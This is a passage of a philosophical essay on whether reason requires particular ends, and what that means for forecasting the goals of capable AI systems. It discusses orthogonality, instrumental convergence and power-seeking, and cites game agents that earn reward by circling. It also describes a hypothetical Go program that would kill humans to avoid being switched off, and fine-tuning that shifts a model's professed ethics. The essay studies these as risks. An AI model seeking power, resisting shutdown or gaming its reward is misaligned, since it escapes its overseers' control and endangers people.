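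The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. They prove that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour:

- The person is indifferent to everything, and her planner produces the same policy whatever the reward.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever her policy picks and 0 for anything else, and her planner always takes the act with the highest immediate reward.
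- She gets the opposite of that reward, and her planner always takes the act with the lowest immediate reward.

The second explanation is the trivial utility function again, applied one act at a time. The proof works because applying the planner to the reward in any correct explanation gives the policy, and a few more lines of program turn the policy into any of the absurd explanations. So none of the absurd explanations can be much longer than the shortest explanation. This assumes a programming language in which these steps are short, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the result fails.

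They also show that simplicity does not distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Howard seems to want to live past fifty but to be too frightened of needles. Suppose instead that he wants to die before fifty, and that his planner treats every reward as if it were its opposite. This explanation predicts the same behaviour, including wearing a seat belt on the way home from the clinic. It is hardly more complicated, since it only adds one minus sign to the reward and another to the planner.

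Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with supporting examples, that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is much more complicated than the absurd ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A complete explanation of someone's choices would have to specify how strongly such numbers affect what she would pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Tversky studied Allais's problem, people differed on which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

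Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we can infer people's goals only with the help of "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They argue that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about who is being irrational. Despite the name, these assumptions don't show that Korsgaard was right, because we can assume that Howard probably wants to live without supposing that reason requires him to want it.

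### Goals that help to predict what happens

We can block the trivial utility function by deciding in advance what utility may depend on and leaving out the agent's own acts. Suppose the woman's utility may depend only on whether she keeps her tooth. She can then prefer keeping it, prefer losing it or be indifferent. If she prefers keeping it, staying at home is a mistake. But if she is indifferent, nothing she does is a mistake, so we also need a reason not to treat everyone as indifferent.

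The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps us to predict its behaviour. If we suppose that the woman is indifferent, we have no basis for expecting one act rather than another. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, combine Dennett's idea with the restriction on outcomes. In their simplest example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and moves in one direction. They measure how goal-directed it is as follows:

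1. Suppose that the mouse gets a utility of +1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it does not.
2. For each level of success the mouse could have, find the most random policy that achieves it. (This allows for a mouse that wants the cheese but is clumsy.)
3. Choose whichever of these policies best predicts what the mouse does.
4. Subtract the score that a random guess would get.

For a single choice among n options, the measure is the average of log(predicted probability of the chosen option), minus log(1/n). If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction scores 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. A random guess scores log ½, or about −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. Goal-directedness would be 0.69 if the mouse always moved towards the cheese and 0 if it moved at random. If we suppose the mouse is indifferent to cheese, its goal-directedness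 is 0 however it behaves.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid in which an agent tries to reach a corner without being blown over a cliff. As they made the agent act randomly more often, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, the score for pursuing that target fell too, although the agent still acted perfectly. More policies can reach a large target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, and it kept scoring highly for pursuing that narrower goal.

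The measure depends heavily on the choice of outcomes. If utility may depend on the agent's acts, any policy without randomness gets the highest possible score, so MacDermott and colleagues warn against measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it outputs. An agent may also have a goal that researchers did not think to include, so a low score does not show that it has no goals. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative to restricting the outcomes.

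This does not conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the measure allows only one kind of planner, which makes random errors. Howard's error is not random. If we look only at his visits to the clinic and whether he lives past fifty, his refusals fit the goal of dying young perfectly. The measure gives him the same high score for the goal of living, because it does not distinguish maximising a utility function from minimising it. We can see the refusals as failures only by looking at the rest of his life. The goal of a long life helps us predict his diet, his use of a seat belt and his yearly check-ups, and needles are the exception. Raz would decide in the same way whether the smoker with the nicotine patch still intends to quit.

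### Testing language models for consistent preferences

A more common way to look for goals in language models is to ask them which of two outcomes they prefer. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted a utility function to the answers by assuming that each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average, so that a model chooses more reliably when the two averages are further apart. The paper found that larger models were less likely to have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and that a utility function predicted their choices more accurately.

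*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) ran a similar test on seven more recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. It asked each model to compare outcomes in four areas (religions, animals, countries and policies). It then fitted a utility function for each model in each area, leaving out some of the pairs. On average, the functions correctly predicted 94.4% of the models' choices in the omitted pairs. The lowest figure among the 28 combinations of model and area was 88.9%.

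Unlike the function built from a policy, these results are not trivial. The researchers fixed the outcomes in advance, and a utility function that fits old answers need not predict new ones. A model that answered at random would have scored about 50%. But a model can rank countries consistently without having any of them as an end. As the paper's title indicates, such preferences may fail to act as incentives.

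*Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that such tests are too easy because they use a fixed set of statements. It varied the content of the statements, fitted the models' preferences using 80% of the pairs, and tested whether the fitted preferences predicted the remaining 20% better than a shuffled ranking would. Models were less coherent than earlier work had suggested. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3%, so the larger model was less coherent in this case.

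Some apparent preferences may also come from the order in which the options appear. In a comparison of 20 models, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that more capable models had fewer circular preferences on a set of Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Excluding models that strongly favoured one position in the order weakened the correlation to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On a second set of tasks, neither correlation was significant after the same exclusion.

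*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found behaviour closer to Maurice's. Models choosing between investment portfolios were almost perfectly transitive, with scores between 0.957 and 1.000, but they violated independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that a preference between two options not depend on which other options are available. Choices can therefore be transitive between pairs and still change when the set of available options changes.

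### Whether the remedies require any ends

A model that prefers whichever portfolio is listed first could be consistent if we described its options as "A listed first" and "A listed second". *AI Revealed Preferences* instead counts models with strong position biases as incoherent, whether or not the bias explains their circular preferences. In effect, it follows Broome in treating some differences between outcomes as irrelevant.

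Such a restriction does not require a model or a person to have any particular end. Someone who cares only about growing leeks can satisfy it, as long as she does not prefer one leek to another merely because it was first on a list. Broome's requirement of indifference is still a requirement on ends in one sense, because someone whose ultimate aim is to take whatever comes first violates it. He is therefore right that it contradicts the view that no preference is irrational by itself. But he shows at most that reason forbids some ends, which is not enough for Korsgaard, whose argument depends on reason requiring some.

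A Humean can also try to do without Broome's requirement by letting the agent's own attitudes determine the outcomes, so that two outcomes differ if she cares about the difference. Evidence that she cares must then come from something other than the choice being assessed. For example, Maurice may have told friends for years that he dreads looking like a coward. If someone else cares, for its own sake, about taking the first item on every list, the Humean has to accept that this person's choices are consistent. That is a strange result, but the axioms still constrain people who do not share this concern.

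Broome could reply that the axioms still do not rule out any pattern of choices, since someone with suitable concerns could rationally choose that way. The Humean can agree. Staying at home did not by itself show that the woman with the bad tooth was irrational either, because her irrationality also depended on whether keeping the tooth was still one of her ends.

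## What follows for the goals of capable AI systems

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave reasons to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent machine would adopt certain ends, even if reason requires them. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goals, the goals it pursues for their own sake, could be. He imagines a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

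Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have this skill and lack whatever else full rationality involves. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays, and so prefers agony on a Tuesday to a mild ache on any other day. Bostrom needs only the claim that this man could be an excellent planner, and takes no view on whether the man is irrational.

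Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, compares Bostrom's thesis with Hume's claim that reason and morality are independent, but says that Bostrom's uses "normatively thinner concepts", intelligence and final goals. So someone can reject Hume's claim and accept Bostrom's. Armstrong makes exceptions for goals that refer to the machine's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient, and for goals so complicated that they would cripple it, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. For any other goal, he argues that a critic who thinks no efficient machine could have it must believe that a human society that badly wanted to build one would fail, even with huge resources and a million years to try. Such a failure seems very unlikely, but the argument establishes only that these machines are possible, not that anyone will build one.

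Bostrom's thesis also does not depend on the Humean theory of motivation, according to which beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Even if believing an action is right can move people by itself, a machine might have stronger desires that override the belief, or it might be very intelligent without ever acquiring it. Its design might also be so alien that it has nothing like our beliefs and desires.

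### From requirements to predictions

Hampton's parity argument would not help anyone predict a machine's goals, because it does not support any particular end. Neither would the weaker form of Korsgaard's conclusion, that anyone who wills an end must regard it as good, since a machine might regard counting sand as good. Only her strong conclusion, that reason requires certain ends, could support a forecast. If the required end is valuing humanity, the forecast needs two further premises, in lines 2 and 3:

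1. Reason requires every agent to value humanity.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems are agents in the sense that line 1 uses.
3. Agents of this kind are reliably moved by what they ought to do.
4. So sufficiently capable AI systems will value humanity.

Korsgaard's arguments concern only line 1. Under the violation condition, reason can require an end only of an agent who could fail to have it, so the requirement doesn't show that every agent has the end. Line 3 would still be true if agents could fail to have the end but never did, but that would need separate evidence, and human history gives little reason to expect it.

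A constitutivist might try to do without line 3 by claiming that nothing counts as an agent unless it values humanity. But then we would have to find out whether a system values humanity before calling it an agent, so we would already be assuming the forecast's conclusion in line 2.

The forecast therefore faces a dilemma. In the first case, a system merely searches for whatever actions will produce the most paperclips. It does not prescribe ends to itself or ask whether they are good, so on Korsgaard's account it may not be an agent, and her requirement does not apply to it. It could still kill people, and Bostrom warns that normative questions should not lead us to overlook systems that fall short of normative standards but have great power over the world.

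If the system is instead an agent in the full sense, it may recognise that it ought to value humanity and still refuse to. Similarly, Howard knows that he ought to have his injections, and the man who spends ten years arranging to ruin his brother may know that it is wrong.

It is reasonable to hope that more capable systems will fail less often to take the means to their ends, because a system that often failed in that way would not be very capable. A machine also might not feel the horror that makes Howard refuse his injections. But the man who ruins his brother is neither weak-willed nor bad at planning, and making him a better planner would only make things worse for his brother. To expect good ends from capable systems, we would need some reason to think that becoming more capable changes a system's ends.

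### Whether intelligence includes reflecting on goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, offer such a reason. They examine an argument that AI threatens human survival. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They accept both premises, but think each is true of a different kind of intelligence. People who expect to lose control of machines imagine a greater form of human-like intelligence, which Müller and Cannon call general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion does not follow.

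They do not think it helps to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and revise them. Someone brought up to count sand could come to see that there are better things to do, and we would expect a machine with far greater general intelligence to be able to see this too. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might never reflect on its goals, but it might not be dangerous either. Chess programs play much better than people but threaten nobody, because they evaluate only chess moves.

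Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It works out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. To be dangerous in this way, the program would have to consider much more than the game itself. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could think of this could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

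That question seems to have no good answer, but Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the orthogonality thesis does not require one. A superintelligent machine might answer moral questions better than any philosopher and write excellent ethics papers without caring about what it morally ought to do. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no instrumental reason to adopt a better goal, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Dung compares this to wanting the football team you play for to win. If you stopped wanting that, you might join the other side, so your present goal gives you a reason to keep it.

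People do revise their final goals, however. Dung suggests that the final goals of AI systems may be best compared to basic human drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons their way out of. He also thinks training may fix these goals independently of the systems' reasoning, and that nothing fixes human goals in this way.

Dung's reply assumes that a consideration can move a system only if it bears on a goal the system already has. Kantians deny this about people. They think someone can keep a promise simply because they made it. If a machine could respond to such reasons, it might give up making paperclips for a reason that had nothing to do with paperclips. But the orthogonality thesis is only the claim that capable machines with bad goals are possible. To refute it, a Kantian would have to show that every sufficiently capable machine would be open to such reasons and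 would act on them. Müller and Cannon give reason to think that a generally intelligent machine could consider moral reasons. They say that anyone who thinks it might lack the motivation to follow them needs to defend that assumption, but the prediction that it would follow them also needs a defence.

One argument assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being moved to do it. It seems to follow that a superintelligence would be moved to act morally. In a 2020 survey cited by Dung, about 65% of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards the link between judgement and motivation.

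Defenders of the link between moral judgement and motivation already have to explain people, perhaps including some psychopaths, who talk about morality competently but are unmoved by it. They usually say that such people do not make genuine moral judgements. They could say the same about a machine that said killing is wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, but Dung observes that this is "not comforting".

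*Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023) claims that a machine, however sophisticated, is not really intelligent unless it does what there is good normative reason to do. We could use the word this way, but the paperclip machine would be just as dangerous, much as Enoch's shmagent is unmoved by hearing that it is not an agent.

Wright and Sparks are mainly proposing a way to design machines, not predicting what machines will do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that machines should try to find out what people want instead of pursuing fixed objectives. Wright and Sparks object that what people want is not always good, and propose that machines reason about which ends are worth pursuing. They do not claim that machines could be autonomous in Kant's sense. If designers have to build in reasoning about ends, we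 should not expect it to come automatically with skill at finding means.

### Goals that a system has to learn

Bostrom's sand-counter starts with a definite final goal, but Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that anyone could program even moderately complex goals in advance. "Maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, and whether a paperclip still counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if there is no paper left to clip. So a superintelligence with a complex final goal would have to learn what that goal is. Petersen thinks that learning final goals amounts to reasoning about them, and that ethics could be part of that reasoning.

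It is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal, because judging one goal against another seems to require a standard. If the standard is some further goal, that further goal was the final goal all along. If there is no standard, the change is arbitrary and the agent has not learned anything. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma". *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) again treats it as an obstacle to designing machines that learn our values.

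In the earlier paper, Petersen answers that the standard can be overall coherence, which is too formal to be a goal but can still guide reasoning. When Dickens's Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, he seems to have gained a better final goal. We could also say that Scrooge always wanted happiness and has found a better means to it. But happiness is such a vague goal that working out what it consists in is hardly different from choosing a final goal. Petersen concludes that there is no sharp line between final goals and means.

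He may be right about that, but coherence rules out little. Petersen grants that someone like Street's coherent Caligula seems possible, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard argued against Korsgaard. He therefore relies on beliefs he expects any superintelligence to have, which together with coherence would be enough for ethical behaviour.

Petersen starts with coherence over time, using Street's version of an example from Parfit. Hortense, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. He thinks this looks more like two conflicting agents in one body than one agent with odd preferences. A single agent's plans require it to cooperate with its future selves.

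A machine whose goal is to count sand can easily cooperate with its future selves, because they will share that goal. Petersen's argument reaches ethics only if the demand for coherence extends from an agent's own future to other beings, and Korsgaard had trouble with much the same step in *Self-Constitution*. Petersen claims only that ethical superintelligence is more probable than Bostrom allows. That is reasonable if machines learn their goals by reasoning about them, but a machine that learns its goals from people might also learn bad ones.

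### Values absorbed from human text

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a different reason for thinking that intelligence and goals are not independent. In animals, knowledge and values evolved together. An animal has to notice what matters for its survival, so its values direct its attention to a few features of its surroundings. Without a filter like this, any intelligence would face the frame problem, which is that nobody can examine every possible consequence of every possible action. For example, a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000^500, or 10^2000, possible versions, too many for any computer to compare.

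Language models avoid this problem by continuing a text in ways that their training makes plausible. Heylighen thinks they absorb human values along with human knowledge. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would not suggest human flesh as a raw material, because hardly anything in its training makes this a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

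Capable systems probably need some way of telling what is relevant, but what is relevant depends on what a system is trying to do. A poisoner has to notice which doses are lethal, just as a physician does, so the need to filter for relevance does not determine a system's final goal. The human values in the training text are a better reason for optimism. But Heylighen says that developers still have to train models to refuse requests for help with bombs or blackmail, and that users can get around this training. If human text alone made harmful answers as improbable as the factory that uses human flesh, developers would not need to train models to refuse.

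Heylighen's argument does not support Korsgaard either. If a model favours decent ends because decent people wrote most of its training text, different text might have led it to favour other ends. We can explain its ends without mentioning what reason requires.

### Power as a means

Even if we cannot predict a system's final goals, we may be able to predict some of the means it will take. Bostrom points out that agents with very different final goals would often have reason to pursue the same things, which he calls instrumental convergence. For example, a machine whose goal is to count grains of sand will probably count more of them if it survives and nobody changes its goal. Bostrom's argument relies only on the instrumental principle. It resembles the Kantian argument, made against Street, that everyone with ends has reason to stay alive and free.

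Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, investigates how far this is true of power. He treats an agent's power as the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. To represent our ignorance of what the agent wants, he supposes that it maximises the expected value of a random utility function. No outcome is more likely than any other to have a high utility, but the agent is not indifferent to everything. (The function depends only on final outcomes, which excludes the trivial functions that make any behaviour optimal.)

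Suppose one choice would let the agent bring about every lottery that another choice would, and more. Tarsney proves that the agent is then more likely than not to make the first choice. If the first choice expands the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will make it with probability 1.

Few real choices are like this, because most options open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict what such agents are likely to choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes from three upwards. With four, the choice is between these options:

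- **Exclude:** The agent rules out any one outcome, and each of the others has a probability of 1/3.
- **Boost:** The agent gives any one outcome a probability of 1/2, and each of the others has a probability of 1/6.

An agent that is easy to please might assign a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth. It gets an expected utility of 1 from excluding the bad outcome, but only 5/6 from boosting a good one. An agent that is hard to please might assign 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest. It gets 1/3 from excluding a bad outcome and 1/2 from boosting the good one. So we cannot tell which option an agent will prefer without knowing something about its goals.

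An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that tempting, unless they already expected to do very well without it or the downsides of seeking it were very large. If many agents compete and none could dominate the others, seeking power is riskier, and we can predict less from instrumental convergence. Tarsney does not defend the orthogonality thesis or claim that real systems will have anything like random goals.

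The sand-counter has reason to seek power only as far as power helps it count sand, so these results do not make power an end that reason requires. But the results suggest that a system that is not an agent in Korsgaard's sense could be dangerous even if its final goal seemed harmless.

### What further training changes

Dung thinks that current methods of training AI systems provide some support for the orthogonality thesis. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to earn a reward, and developers can choose almost any reward. Some systems that play video games have learned to collect points by going round in circles, without playing the game as its designers intended. If the reward counts as a system's goal, these systems pursue pointless goals skilfully. Dung admits that perhaps only certain rewards could train a system to handle a wide range of real-world tasks. He adds that a system's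 final goal is harder to identify if developers train it in other ways.

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how further training affects a language model's apparent ethics. They trained Mistral-7B, a small model, only to be helpful, then trained copies of it on 1,000 more examples each. Half of these were ordinary helpful answers. The other half were answers to harmful requests, such as a question about the best time of day to rob a shop. A second model had revised these answers to fit one of four sets of principles, based on consequentialism, Kantian ethics, virtue ethics and the idea that AI should be subordinate to humans. Some copies were trained on harmful requests from many categories, and others on requests involving only harassment or only illegal acts.

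Training on a single category made the copies safer in general than the original helpful model, even on categories that the researchers had filtered out of the examples. The copies also expressed ethical views that matched their principles. A copy trained on a single category of consequentialist answers agreed significantly more with consequentialist statements than with Kantian ones. Earlier researchers had found the opposite effect, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Del Pinal and colleagues explain both effects by supposing that models learn to simulate many characters from human text, and that further training brings out one of them.

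So a small amount of further training can lead a model to profess quite different ethical views. We would expect this if a model's knowledge does not determine its goals. It also fits part of Heylighen's account, since each of the characters expressing these views would come from human text, but it suggests that the text does not determine which character a model will adopt.

The safety test and the ethical questions measure which requests a model will help with and which statements it endorses, so they do not show whether the copies remained equally capable at tasks such as programming or mathematics. To show that training had changed a model's apparent ends and left its capability largely intact, researchers would also have to compare its performance on unrelated tasks before and after training. It is also doubtful whether endorsing a statement amounts to having an end. A model might agree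 that it has a duty to follow moral rules whatever the consequences and then break those rules when it carries out a task.

Better evidence could count against the forecast that every sufficiently capable system will value humanity, without refuting Korsgaard. Suppose developers gave a highly capable system a physician's ends and then a poisoner's, and it pursued both with equal skill. The forecast would be false, but Korsgaard could still say that the system ought to have had other ends when it was a poisoner, or that it was never an agent. An experiment on a small model cannot show whether developers could change a much more capable model's ends in this way without making it less skilled.
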